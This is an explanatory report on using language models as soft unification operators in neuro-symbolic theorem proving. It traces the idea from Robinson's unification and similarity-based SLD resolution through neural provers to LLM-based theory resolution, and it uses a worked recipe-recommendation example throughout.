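# Language Models as Unification Operators in Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning

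## What is unification, and why give the job to a language model?

Neuro-symbolic reasoning combines symbolic reasoners, which derive conclusions from written statements by fixed rules of logic, with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. In their review of the field, Belle and Marcus call it a "broad church" and argue that it offers the most promising path to AI systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. One branch of the field gives a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) a single narrow task inside a logical proof. The symbolic reasoner builds the proof, and when two statements have to match but are worded differently, the language model decides whether they are close enough in meaning, or whether the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. The classical, exact version of this matching step is called unification.

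### The recipe example

A diner asks for a seafood recipe "with a kick to it". The candidates are Garlic Shrimp and Cajun Catfish Stew, and the stew is the right answer. *Verifiable, Debuggable, and Repairable Commonsense Logical Reasoning via LLM-based Theory Resolution* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this request to illustrate its system, and this section uses a simplified version of it.

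A symbolic reasoner tries to prove a statement, called the goal, using a set of facts and rules called the knowledge base. A fact assigns a property to a particular thing. For example, `catfish(stew)` means that the stew is a catfish dish. Here `catfish` is a predicate, the name of a property, and `stew` is a constant, the name of one thing. A rule covers many things, so it contains a variable, such as `X`, which can stand for any recipe.

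| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Garlic Shrimp is a shrimp dish. | `shrimp(garlic_shrimp)` |
| Garlic Shrimp is a garlic dish. | `garlic(garlic_shrimp)` |
| The stew is a catfish dish. | `catfish(stew)` |
| The stew is Cajun. | `cajun(stew)` |
| A recipe suits the diner if it is seafood and has a kick. | `suits(X) if seafood(X) and kick(X)` |

Many provers store all of this in one format, the clause. A clause is a list of simple statements, which may be negated, joined by "or". A fact is a clause with one statement. A rule can be written as a clause because "A if B" means the same as "A or not B", so the last line of the table becomes `suits(X) or not seafood(X) or not kick(X)`.

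### Unification

To use a fact or a rule, the prover has to recognise that it is relevant to the current goal. In the survey *Unification* (1989), Knight states the problem abstractly: given two descriptions, "can we find an object z that fits both descriptions?" In logic, the descriptions are expressions containing variables, and unification means finding values for the variables that make the two expressions identical. The list of values is called a substitution.

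The goal `catfish(X)` means "is there a catfish dish?" Replacing `X` with `stew` makes it identical to the fact `catfish(stew)`, so the two unify under the substitution {X = stew}. The goal `seafood(stew)` does not unify with the same fact, because neither expression has a variable to fill in and `seafood` and `catfish` are different symbols.

The standard procedure comes from Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965). (Knight notes that the logician Jacques Herbrand described an algorithm in his 1930 thesis, but the modern use and notation come from Robinson.) The algorithm finds the first place where the two expressions differ. If one of the differing parts is a variable, the algorithm replaces that variable everywhere with the other part and looks for the next difference. If neither is a variable, it reports failure. Suppose the cookbook also recorded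 which foods go together. Then `goes_with(X, rice)` and `goes_with(stew, Y)` differ first at `X` and `stew`, so `X` becomes `stew`. They differ next at `rice` and `Y`, so `Y` becomes `rice`, and both expressions now read `goes_with(stew, rice)`. Robinson proved that whenever two expressions can be unified, the algorithm finds the most general substitution that unifies them, meaning one that specifies no more than the match requires.

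The procedure does not depend on what the symbols mean. Renaming `catfish` to `p17` throughout would leave every match the same.

### From matches to proofs

The five statements in the table do not prove anything about either recipe, because nothing connects shrimp or catfish to seafood. Suppose a person adds three rules by hand: `seafood(X) if shrimp(X)`, `seafood(X) if catfish(X)` and `kick(X) if cajun(X)`.

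Backward chaining proves a goal by finding a rule that concludes it and then proving that rule's conditions. The following example uses the goal `suits(X)`, which represents the question "Is there a recipe that suits the diner?"

1. The goal unifies with the conclusion of the `suits` rule, which leaves two new goals, `seafood(X)` and `kick(X)`.
2. The goal `seafood(X)` unifies with the conclusion of the shrimp rule. That rule's condition, `shrimp(X)`, unifies with the fact about Garlic Shrimp, so X = garlic_shrimp.
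3. The substitution carries over to the remaining goal, which is now `kick(garlic_shrimp)`. The only rule about kicks requires `cajun(garlic_shrimp)`, and no fact matches that.
4. The prover backtracks: it undoes the substitution and tries the catfish rule instead. Now X = stew, the remaining goal is `kick(stew)`, and the fact `cajun(stew)` satisfies it. The answer is the stew.

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works this way. Resolution, Robinson's inference rule, is more general. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other the negation of a statement that unifies with it, removes the pair, and joins what is left into a new clause. A proof by refutation denies the goal, here with `not suits(stew)`, and shows that the denial leads to a contradiction.

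1. Cancelling it against the `suits` rule leaves `not seafood(stew) or not kick(stew)`.
2. The catfish rule turns this into `not catfish(stew) or not kick(stew)`.
3. The fact `catfish(stew)` removes the first half and leaves `not kick(stew)`.
4. The Cajun rule turns that into `not cajun(stew)`.
5. The fact `cajun(stew)` cancels it, and nothing remains.

The empty clause is a contradiction, so the denial was false and the stew suits the diner. These are the same steps as in the successful branch of backward chaining, written in a different form. The two methods are also historically related; Knight recounts that Prolog began as a tightly constrained resolution prover.

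Soundness makes such a proof worth having. An inference rule is sound if it allows only logical consequences of the premises. The conclusion can still be false if a premise is false. Given a rule that all catfish dishes are desserts, a sound prover will derive that the catfish stew is a dessert. Robinson also required that an algorithm be able to decide whether an alleged use of the rule is valid. He did not require each step to be simple enough for a person to grasp at a glance, since a machine would carry it out.

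The soundness of the whole proof depends on the matching step. Robinson's algorithm does not replace a variable with an expression that contains that same variable, because the replacement would never end. Most Prolog interpreters of the 1980s skipped this test to save time. Knight reproduces an example in which a Prolog program contains only the fact that every number is less than its successor. When asked whether there is a number whose successor is less than it, Prolog wrongly answers yes, even though everything except the matching step works as designed.

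### Why exact matching fails on ordinary language

Without the three hand-added rules, the prover still reduces `suits(X)` to `seafood(X)` and `kick(X)`. But when it looks for something that unifies with `seafood(X)`, it finds only shrimp, garlic, catfish and Cajun, none of which does, so the proof fails for both recipes. The prover also can't show whether one recipe came closer than the other, because exact unification doesn't measure closeness.

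Part of the trouble is wording. If the cookbook had tagged the stew as `spicy(stew)`, the goal `kick(stew)` would still have failed, because a formal language assigns "spicy" and "a kick to it" completely different predicates, as Toroghi and colleagues point out. The thesis *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) gives a simpler example, in which a prover fails to complete a proof because one statement uses `grandfatherOf` and the other `grandpaOf`. The problem gets worse with longer expressions. If a system treats whole sentences as symbols, any change in phrasing or word order produces a new symbol, so two sentences that any reader would consider equivalent do not unify.

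The other part is background knowledge. The proof is missing the general fact that all catfish is seafood, which the cookbook omits because its readers already know it. A dictionary of synonyms wouldn't supply this fact, because "catfish" and "seafood" don't mean the same thing. The step from "Cajun" to "has a kick" also needs an unstated generalization, and that one has exceptions.

A person can patch both kinds of gap by writing more rules. In an example from *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), a system has to prove that flu is contagious but knows only that influenza is. It succeeds because someone has recorded that "influenza" is another name for "flu" and has written a rule that carries contagiousness from one name to the other. The expert systems of earlier decades consisted of hand-written knowledge like this, and Weir and colleagues note that they were expensive and brittle.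 Three extra rules are enough for two recipes and one request, but a request for something "light" or "not too fishy" would need more.

### What a language model can contribute

Unification over symbols is an explicit operation that can be written down. *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language* (2021) contrasts this with free text, where the input has no explicit structure and a machine has to learn the operation from examples.

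An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, arranged so that expressions with similar meanings lie close together. Comparing two embeddings gives a degree of similarity, whereas exact matching gives only yes or no. But this similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture the fact that a catfish stew satisfies a request for seafood while a seafood platter may not satisfy a request for catfish.

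Entailment has a direction, since one statement entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. An entailment model is a language model trained to estimate the probability that one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Toroghi and colleagues use one with 406 million parameters, much smaller than the chatbots they compare it with. It gives the step from "shrimp" to "seafood" a higher probability than the step from "garlic" to "seafood", which is the kind of distinction the recipe example needs.

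Soft unification, which some papers call weak or fuzzy unification, matches two different expressions when they are close enough in meaning. The idea is older than large language models, since similarity-based logic programming already allowed different symbols to match to a degree. Soft unification can be used in resolution proofs through theory resolution, in which an outside reasoner may declare two differently worded statements contradictory so that they cancel.

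A soft match relies on an unwritten premise. When a prover lets the fact `catfish(stew)` satisfy the goal `seafood(stew)`, it assumes the bridging premise "whatever is catfish is seafood". Adding that premise to the knowledge base would make the proof an ordinary sound one. Soft matching therefore preserves the logic as long as every bridging premise is true, but the only evidence for that is the model's probability. If the model accepts a false premise (a false match), the prover may derive a false conclusion through valid steps. If it rejects a true one (a missed match), the prover may fail to find a good proof that exists. Soft matching also weakens Robinson's further requirement, because a program can check that the model's score was high enough, but no algorithm can determine whether the score was right.

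### Translator, reasoner or matcher

Matching is one of three jobs a language model can do in logical reasoning, and researchers have done a good deal of work on the other two.

As a translator, the model turns text into logical statements and passes them to an exact prover. *VERUS-LM* (2025) notes that symbolic engines derive conclusions that are provably correct and usually explainable. But *NLProlog* (2019) called the conversion of text into logic brittle and error-prone. Language models have since made it more workable, though Toroghi and colleagues still report frequent errors in both grammar and meaning. LINC, one of the systems they describe, translates each problem several times and takes a majority vote. Even a correct translation of the diner's request would leave `kick` and `spicy` as unrelated symbols unless a person or the model also wrote a rule connecting them.

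Or the model can do all the reasoning itself and explain its answer in prose. Toroghi and colleagues gave the recipe request to four chatbots this way. Three chose the stew, and the fourth, Gemma 7B, chose Garlic Shrimp and said it had a "spicy kick". Those models are old now, and poor reasoning is no longer the main objection. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) accepts that modern models are strong at deductive reasoning and examines how much needless inference they make when most of the information is irrelevant. The remaining objection is that nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer follows from the written explanation, even if every line of the explanation is correct.

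From here on, this report focuses on the matcher, which decides whether two expressions match while a symbolic procedure builds the proof. Some systems also use language models for other jobs. Toroghi and colleagues have one model translate sentences into clauses and another score the matches, and Weir and colleagues also use a model to propose rules. Unlike models in those other jobs, the matcher answers only one small question at a time, such as whether catfish is seafood. *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes the knowledge inside language models as vast but inconsistent and incomplete, which makes them poor knowledge bases. The matcher still draws on that knowledge, but a person who doubts the conclusion can look up each answer it gave.

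## How was exact matching loosened before large language models?

The simplest way to loosen exact matching is to give the prover a list of symbols that may stand in for each other, with a number for how well each pair fits. Formato, Gerla and Sessa (2000) proposed to "soften" unification in this way, so that two expressions could match if they were similar to a certain degree. Sessa (2002), in *Approximate reasoning by similarity-based SLD resolution*, built the idea into SLD resolution, the restricted form of resolution that Prolog uses. Later systems replaced the hand-written numbers with learned vectors, and then with vectors from a language model, but changed the rest of the prover much less.

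### A hand-written table of similar symbols

Sessa's matching procedure, weak unification, needs a similarity relation, a table that gives each pair of symbols a degree between 0 and 1. Aït-Kaci and Pasi (2017), in *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures*, restate it as four rewriting rules, only one of which differs from ordinary unification. A match starts with a degree of 1. When the algorithm meets two different symbols, it looks up their similarity, keeps the smaller of that number and the current degree, and then matches their arguments. Variables take on values as they do in ordinary unification. If the degree falls to 0, the match fails. Otherwise the result is a substitution and a degree.

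Suppose a person enters a similarity score of 0.7 for catfish and seafood and 0.6 for Cajun and kick. The goal `seafood(X)` now matches the fact `catfish(stew)` at 0.7, with X = stew, and `kick(stew)` matches `cajun(stew)` at 0.6. The proof score is the lower of the two, 0.6, and the program can prove that the stew suits the diner without any of the three hand-added rules.

Aït-Kaci and Pasi call weak unification simple and conservative. Its substitutions need no new format, and it reduces to ordinary unification when every degree in the table is 0 or 1. *Similarity-based SLD resolution and its role for web knowledge discovery* (Loia, Senatore and Sessa, 2004) describes SiLog, a working Prolog interpreter that uses it. Weak unification still fails when two expressions have different numbers of arguments. Aït-Kaci and Pasi therefore extend it with a record of which argument corresponds to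 which, so that a `person` entry with three fields can match an `individual` entry with four.

The table also has to obey some conditions. Blandi and Sessa, in *A multi context-based Approximate Reasoning*, require that every symbol be similar to itself at degree 1, that similarity be the same in both directions, and that it be transitive in the following sense:

similarity(x, z) ≥ min(similarity(x, y), similarity(y, z))

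Under these conditions, any threshold divides the symbols into separate groups, and the prover can treat each group as a single symbol. This simplifies the theory, but the conditions are hard to meet with ordinary words. If shrimp and catfish are each similar to seafood at 0.7, they must be similar to each other at 0.7 or more, so a diner who asks for catfish may get the Garlic Shrimp.

Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In an example by Blandi and Sessa, a man and a gorilla have a similarity of 0.8 in body shape but only 0.2 in aggressiveness, while a tiger and a shark have a similarity of 0 in body shape and 0.8 in aggressiveness. A prover with a single similarity table has to use the same score for a pair in every query.

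### The Neural Theorem Prover learns the similarities

A table for a thousand symbols has about half a million pairs, so filling it in by hand is no easier than writing rules. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) replaced the table with the Neural Theorem Prover, which learns a vector for every predicate and constant. The vectors start random, and training moves them until symbols that play similar roles lie close together.

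A radial basis function, a function that depends only on distance, turns the distance between two vectors into a match score:

score(a, b) = exp(−‖v_a − v_b‖ / 2μ²)

Here v_a and v_b are the vectors of the two symbols, and μ is a constant that controls how fast the score falls with distance. Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, which makes the denominator 1. Identical vectors then score 1, vectors at distance 1 score 0.37, and vectors at distance 3 score 0.05.

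The rest is backward chaining with a running score. The prover matches two statements position by position. A variable takes the value opposite it and leaves the score unchanged. For two symbols, the prover computes a match score and keeps the minimum of that and the score so far. It tries every fact and rule for every goal, down to a fixed depth, and the goal's final score is the maximum over all the proofs it finds.

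Suppose a knowledge base contains the facts `dadOf(abe, homer)` and `parentOf(homer, bart)` and the rule `grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)`. An exact prover given the goal `grandpaOf(abe, bart)` would fail at the first step, because no fact or rule uses the predicate `grandpaOf`. Suppose also that training has placed `grandpaOf` at distance 0.1 from `grandfatherOf`, and `dadOf` at distance 0.3 from `fatherOf`.

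1. The goal matches the conclusion of the rule at exp(−0.1) = 0.90, with X = abe and Y = bart. The running score is 0.90.
2. The first condition, `fatherOf(abe, Z)`, matches `dadOf(abe, homer)` at exp(−0.3) = 0.74, with Z = homer. The running score drops to 0.74.
3. The second condition, now `parentOf(homer, bart)`, is identical to a fact and scores 1. The proof score stays at 0.74.

The prover also tries to match the goal directly with `parentOf(homer, bart)`, which means accepting `grandpaOf` for `parentOf` and `abe` for `homer`. If those distances are 1.2 and 0.9, the scores are 0.30 and 0.41, and this one-step proof gets 0.30. Unless another proof scores higher, the goal's score is 0.74.

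During training, the system hides a known fact and tries to prove it from the rest of the knowledge base, with a target score of 1. It also swaps constants at random to produce statements that are probably false, with a target of 0. Every operation in the proof is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in each vector would change the score and adjust the vectors to bring the score closer to its target. It can learn rules in the same way. A person supplies a template such as `r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)`, and training finds vectors for the three unknown predicates. Replacing each vector with the nearest known predicate makes the rule readable.

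Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the prover with ComplEx, a model that scores facts directly from vectors and builds no proofs. On the hardest version of a task about which region a country belongs to, the prover scored 56.68 out of 100 against 48.44 for ComplEx, though with a spread of 17.6 points. On a database of kinship relations, it ranked the right fact first in 48% of tests, against 70% for ComplEx. The prover had not learned good vectors from matching alone. They then trained the two models together on shared vectors, and by their count this combined version beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. On kinship, it ranked the right fact first more often than ComplEx did (76% against 70%) but placed it in the top ten less often (89% against 98%).

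The learned rules are easy to inspect. For example, one rule puts a country in the same region as its neighbour, with a confidence of 0.63, and a reader can see that it has exceptions.

Two weaknesses shaped the systems that followed. First, any two symbols match to some degree, so a proof attempt fails only when the numbers of arguments differ, the prover runs into a cycle or it reaches the depth limit. This increases the number of proofs, and the largest knowledge base in the experiments had fewer than 11,000 facts. Second, the prover has no information beyond its knowledge base, so the vectors of `catfish` and `seafood` will move together only if the facts there use the two words in similar ways.

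### Vectors that come from text

*NLProlog* brought in outside knowledge by taking some of its vectors from Sent2Vec, a sentence encoder pretrained on a large body of text. The system makes a fact from every pair of names in a sentence, storing the two names and using the sentence, with blanks in their place, as the predicate. "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" contains three names, so it yields three facts.

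The match score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Training adjusts a small network on top of Sent2Vec, which stays fixed. To keep the search manageable, the prover ignores matches that score below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and rises whenever the prover finds a better proof. This never loses the best proof, because a proof's score can't rise as the proof gets longer. The starting threshold is loose, since two vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common, score 0.5.

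The experiments used questions that often require several documents to answer. MedHop questions are about which drugs interact, and WikiHop questions are about properties such as a game's developer or a singer's record label. The baselines were two neural question-answering models, BiDAF and FastQA. The table gives percent accuracy on development questions and, where the paper reports it, the number of questions.

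| Task | Best baseline | NLProlog | NLProlog without rules | NLProlog without the trained network for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHop | 52.63 | 65.78 | 64.33 | 37.13 |
| WikiHop publisher (54) | 75.93 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 68.52 |
| WikiHop developer (29) | 68.97 | 68.97 | 68.97 | 41.38 |
| WikiHop country (194) | 66.49 | 77.84 | 74.23 | 72.16 |
| WikiHop record label (283) | 78.09 | 79.51 | 74.91 | 64.66 |

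NLProlog lost its MedHop lead on the hidden test set, where it scored 29.3%, 6.1 points above FastQA but 18.5 points below BiDAF. Outside researchers could not examine the questions to find out why.

In the last two columns, removing the rules hurts performance only a little, while removing the trained network for names hurts it a great deal, so much of the apparent reasoning was matching. In one proof, the system showed that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia by making the hall's vector similar enough to that of Saint Petersburg. The conclusion is true, but it rests on the false premise that the hall and the city are the same thing. Such matching also produced wrong answers. *NLProlog* examined 55 questions that a baseline answered correctly and the system did not, and in 49% of them the prover had matched the wrong names, for instance by choosing a record label because it came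 from the artist's country.

### Any function can be a unifier

Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci (2022), in *Braid*, raised two objections to NLProlog. People can't directly read its learned rules, because the predicates in them are vectors, and a symbol keeps the same vector whatever the context. In their own reasoner, Braid, the unifier is a replaceable part. It can be any function that takes two statements, plus the knowledge base as context, and returns a list of results. Each result contains three things:

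- a substitution, which may replace variables, constants or even the predicate;
- a score between 0 and 1;
- metadata, meaning whatever the function used to reach its decision, which Braid can show in the final explanation.

Both exact unification and a neural network fit this description. Braid's default matcher runs BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the text from which the symbols came. It then compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity and takes a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, unlike a minimum, a good match on one argument can make up for a poor match on another. For events, Braid multiplies the participants' scores instead.

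In one example, a children's story says that Zoey puts her plant near a sunny window, and the question is why she "places" it there. `put` and `place` are different predicates, but both events have the same agent, object and destination, so a matcher that takes this into account can accept the pair with a score of 0.9. The proof lists the match and its score on a separate line, alongside the facts and rules. A second neural model generates missing rules during reasoning, such as the rule that a plant in contact with light becomes healthy.

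Braid correctly answered 60% of 50 questions about ten children's stories, compared with 38% for the best existing systems. In a larger test, systems chose the more plausible of two endings to each of 1,871 short stories. Braid's best version scored 89.88%, compared with 86.15% for a neural model trained end to end and 90.6% for the best published system listed. The contribution of soft matching is hard to isolate. A version of Braid that used exact matching on raw text scored 87.17%, and one that used soft matching on parsed sentences scored 87.76%. The parsing may account for this difference of eleven stories.

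### What should a match score mean?

By this point, systems combined scores by minimum, product or weighted sum, mostly because it worked. Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, asked what properties a score should have to make sense. To illustrate their argument, suppose white matches grey at 0.5, grey matches black at 0.5, and white matches black at only 0.25.

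A proof should not score higher by matching two symbols through an intermediate symbol than by matching them directly, a requirement Maene and De Raedt call non-redundancy. Combining scores by minimum can violate it. For example, if matching white directly to black scores 0.25, but white to grey and grey to black each score 0.5, then going through grey scores min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. Sessa's transitivity condition would prevent this, but only by raising the score between white and black to 0.5, and then grey is no longer between them. Maene and De Raedt prove that a system that combines scores by minimum can satisfy non-redundancy or represent in-between symbols, but not both.

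A score should also be well defined, meaning that a goal gets the same score in any two logically equivalent knowledge bases. Suppose one knowledge base has the rule `same(X, X) if colour(X)` and the facts that white, grey and black are colours. A second keeps the colour facts but replaces the rule with `same(white, white)`, `same(grey, grey)` and `same(black, black)`. The goal `same(white, black)` scores 0.25 in the first but 0.5 in the second, where it can match `same(grey, grey)`.

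The last problem is that training produces sparse gradients. In the proof about Abe and Bart, the final score depends only on the distance between `dadOf` and `fatherOf`, because that was the weakest match in the best proof. A training step therefore changes only those two vectors. If the random starting vectors favour a wrong proof, training keeps improving that proof and may never find the right one.

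Maene and De Raedt's system, DeepSoftLog, extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts have probabilities. DeepSoftLog treats a soft match as another uncertain fact, such as "white matches black, with probability 0.25". The score of a proof is the product of the probabilities of the facts it uses, and the score of a goal is the probability that at least one of its proofs holds. The calculation does not count a fact twice if two proofs share it.

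The match score is e^(−d), where d is a distance between vectors. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly.

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), and therefore e^(−d(x, z)) ≥ e^(−d(x, y)) × e^(−d(y, z))

DeepSoftLog multiplies the match scores in a proof, so a detour can never score higher than the direct match. The route from white through grey to black scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the direct one, and grey can stay in the middle. Every match in every proof also affects the result, so all of them receive a gradient. The Neural Theorem Prover's formula already had the form e^(−d), so the decisive change is the multiplication. DeepSoftLog also measures distance as an angle, which helps with training, and lets the programmer choose which symbols may match softly. Multiplication also gives long proofs lower scores. Ten matches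 at 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.35, which matters for how errors accumulate along a proof.

Maene and De Raedt use ProbLog to derive their claim that DeepSoftLog is well defined, after translating each program so that its soft matches appear as explicit facts. The claim therefore covers only programs that are equivalent after the translation. The two colour programs are not equivalent, since the translated version with the rule gives 0.25 and the translated version with the list gives about 0.44 or more.

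On the hardest version of the country task, DeepSoftLog scored 97.90, compared with 56.68 for the Neural Theorem Prover. When Maene and De Raedt switched DeepSoftLog back to minimum and maximum on the middle version, its score fell from 97.67 to 23.73. This supports their argument about gradients, but it overstates the case against the minimum, since the original Neural Theorem Prover scored 87.40 on that version. Exact inference in the probabilistic approach is often intractable, and the usual shortcut of keeping only the best few proofs brings back the problem of training on the wrong proof.

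Work on learned vectors has continued alongside language models. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2025) return to the pairing that had helped in 2017, of neural provers with knowledge graph embedding models such as ComplEx. Embedding models are easy to train but hard to interpret, while neural provers are easy to interpret but hard to train. Cui and colleagues used embedding models to give the provers better-organised vectors, which improved accuracy. In a separate variant, they replaced the prover with embedding operations, which cut evaluation time more than a thousandfold on WN18RR, a large dataset, with a mild loss of accuracy. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes training vectors so that statements are close together if they unify and far apart otherwise.

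### Similarity has no direction

All these measures are symmetric, a limit that better training doesn't remove. Sessa's similarity is symmetric by definition, as are the distance, cosine and angle between two vectors. Maene and De Raedt list symmetry among the "modest" assumptions behind their formula, and it is modest for synonyms such as `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf`.

A symmetric similarity score doesn't suit catfish and seafood, because not all seafood is catfish. If the two match at 0.7, a catfish stew satisfies a request for seafood at 0.7, but a dish described only as `seafood(platter)` also satisfies a request for catfish at 0.7. No threshold can accept the first match and reject the second, because their scores are equal. Comparing whole sentences doesn't help either. *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (2025) does this by retrieving the stored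 sentences nearest to a query.

Transitivity makes the problem worse. If shrimp and catfish each match seafood at 0.7, they must also match each other, at 0.7 or more under Sessa's condition and at 0.49 or more under DeepSoftLog's, even though they are clearly different dishes.

Some methods partly avoided treating similarity as symmetric. NLProlog keeps separate vectors for predicates in goals and rules and for predicates in facts, on the grounds that the same words can mean different things in the two places. A goal about catfish and a fact about seafood can then score differently from a goal about seafood and a fact about catfish. But the goal-side vectors are trained on the particular task, so the system would have to learn the direction from example questions. Written rules also have a direction, as do type hierarchies such as the one in order-sorted feature logic, which Milanese and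 Pasi combine with similarity in *Similarity Based Reasoning With Order Sorted Feature Logic*. In both cases, somebody first has to record that catfish is a kind of seafood.

An entailment model takes its two sentences in a fixed order, so it can give a high probability to the step from catfish to seafood and a low one to the reverse.

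## How can a language model do the matching inside a resolution proof?

Ordinary resolution cancels a statement only against the negation of a statement that unifies with it, so `catfish(stew)` and `not seafood(stew)` do not cancel. Stickel's *Theory Resolution* (1983) proposed a version in which they can cancel if an outside reasoner recognises the contradiction. Stickel had hand-built concept hierarchies in mind. Four decades later, Toroghi and colleagues used an entailment model as the outside reasoner in a system named LLM-TRes. A 2025 successor, LLM-TH, extends the method to larger knowledge bases.

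### Theory resolution

Stickel wanted to stop provers from wasting effort on background rules. For example, an ordinary resolution prover combines the rule "if x < y and y < z, then x < z" with the single fact a < b to derive an endless series of consequences, although those two clauses can never produce a contradiction. He moved such rules, which together make up the theory, out of the knowledge base and into a separate procedure. The prover calls this procedure only to find out which statements conflict under the theory. In *A Unified Approach to Theory Reasoning*, Baumgartner, Furbach and Petermann call the prover the foreground reasoner and the procedure the background reasoner.

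One of Stickel's examples is a theory containing the rule that every man is a person. Suppose the prover has the fact `man(john)` and the clause `not person(X) or not robot(X)`, which means that no person is a robot. The theory implies that John is a person, so `man(john)` cancels `not person(X)`, with X = john, and leaves `not robot(john)`. The step works in only one direction. The prover can't conclude that Mary is not a person from the fact that she is not a man. The similarity scores of the earlier systems couldn't express this one-way relation.

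Theory resolution comes in two forms. The total form needs a background reasoner that can find a contradiction in any set of clauses about the theory's predicates, which is difficult. The partial form needs one that can compare two statements at a time, but the reasoner may attach a condition to its answer. Suppose the theory says that a dish is surf and turf if it contains both beef and seafood. The goal is `surf_and_turf(platter)`, and the knowledge base contains `beef(platter)`. That fact alone does not contradict the negated goal, `not surf_and_turf(platter)`, since the platter might have no seafood. Partial theory resolution cancels the two anyway and leaves the condition `not seafood(platter)`, which Stickel calls the residue, for the prover to refute.

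Stickel proved both forms of theory resolution sound and complete: the prover can reach a contradiction exactly when the knowledge base and the theory together contain one. The longer article, *Automated Deduction By Theory Resolution* (Stickel, 1985), compares solutions of a well-known challenge problem, Schubert's Steamroller, with and without built-in theories. His aim was efficiency. People had already written down the background knowledge, and theory resolution kept it from slowing the search.

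### Phrases in place of symbols

LLM-TRes keeps Stickel's rule but replaces the written theory with a language model. This changes the purpose, because the model supplies background knowledge that nobody has written down.

The predicates are now English phrases, so whether two statements clash depends on whether one phrase entails the other. If "catfish" entails "seafood", then nothing can be catfish without being seafood. When the prover has `not seafood(stew)` and finds `catfish(stew)`, LLM-TRes uses a language model to estimate the probability that "catfish" entails "seafood". The model is a version of BART trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled for entailment.

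Ordinary unification still assigns values to the variables. Baumgartner and colleagues distinguish theory resolution from theory unification, in which the two predicates must be the same and the theory affects only how their arguments match. LLM-TRes does roughly the reverse, using the model to compare the predicates and ordinary Robinson unification to match the arguments.

Even in the partial form, Stickel required a background reasoner to return a residue, whereas a language model returns only a probability. The model can score the steps from "beef" and from "seafood" to "surf and turf" separately, and it should score both low because neither is enough alone. It cannot return "yes, if there is also seafood", so a conclusion that depends on two facts jointly still needs a written rule.

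Negation causes a subtler difficulty. "Whatever is catfish is seafood" and "whatever is not seafood is not catfish" are logically equivalent, and a theory in Stickel's sense treats them alike, but a language model may give them different probabilities because they are worded differently. Toroghi and colleagues trace the few errors LLM-TRes makes on one set of deduction problems to this weakness.

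### The search

LLM-TRes starts from the negated goal and works backwards.

1. Put the negated goal in a queue, with a score of 1 and a length of 0.
2. Take out the clause with the highest score. If two clauses have equal scores, take the one with the shorter proof. This is the active clause.
3. If the active clause is empty, the proof is complete. Record it with its score and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, compare the embedding of the active clause with the embeddings of the clauses in the knowledge base, and keep the b nearest. The number b is a setting.
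5. For each of those b clauses, cancel a pair of statements and join what is left into a new clause. Its score is the score of the active clause multiplied by the probability that the statement from the knowledge base entails the statement that the active clause denies. Put the new clause in the queue and return to step 2.

The search stops when it has enough proofs or reaches a limit on the number of steps. An exact match contributes a factor of 1, so the score of a finished proof with n soft matches is

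proof score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is one entailment probability. As in NLProlog, a proof's score can't rise as the proof gets longer, so the first complete proof to leave the queue is the best one that the search could have found.

It may not be the best one that exists, because step 4 uses embeddings to shortlist clauses. This shortlist is crude because embeddings measure similarity without direction. A clause left off the shortlist never gets an entailment score, even if that score would have been high. In a test that mixed unrelated rules into the knowledge base, Toroghi and colleagues set b to 15 and used embeddings from GPT-3.

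A language model's entailment probability can be read as e^(−d), like a DeepSoftLog score, if the "distance" d from catfish to seafood may differ from the distance back. This restores direction but loses the guarantee that distances obey the triangle inequality, so matching through a third phrase may score higher than matching directly.

### The recipe example with scores

The diner's request shows how the arithmetic works. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

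| Phrase in the cookbook | Entails "seafood" | Entails "kick" |
|---|---|---|
| shrimp | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| garlic | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| catfish | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cajun | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For Garlic Shrimp, the prover begins with `not suits(garlic_shrimp)`. The `suits` rule matches exactly and leaves `not seafood(garlic_shrimp) or not kick(garlic_shrimp)`, still with a score of 1. Working left to right, the prover can cancel `not seafood(garlic_shrimp)` with the shrimp fact, at 0.98, or with the garlic fact, at 0.05. Both new clauses are `not kick(garlic_shrimp)`, and the prover takes the one with 0.98 from the queue first. It then cancels that clause with the garlic fact, at 0.40, so the proof score is 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392.

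For the stew, the best match for "seafood" is catfish, at 0.30, and the best match for "kick" is Cajun, at 0.90. The proof score is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, so the diner gets the Garlic Shrimp.

The stew lost because the model gave too low a probability to the step from catfish to seafood. Any probability above 0.44 would have made the stew win. Combining scores by taking their minimum would not have helped, since the shrimp would still lead by 0.40 to 0.30. A person can fix the error by adding the rule that all catfish is seafood, which counts as an exact match and raises the stew's score to 0.90.

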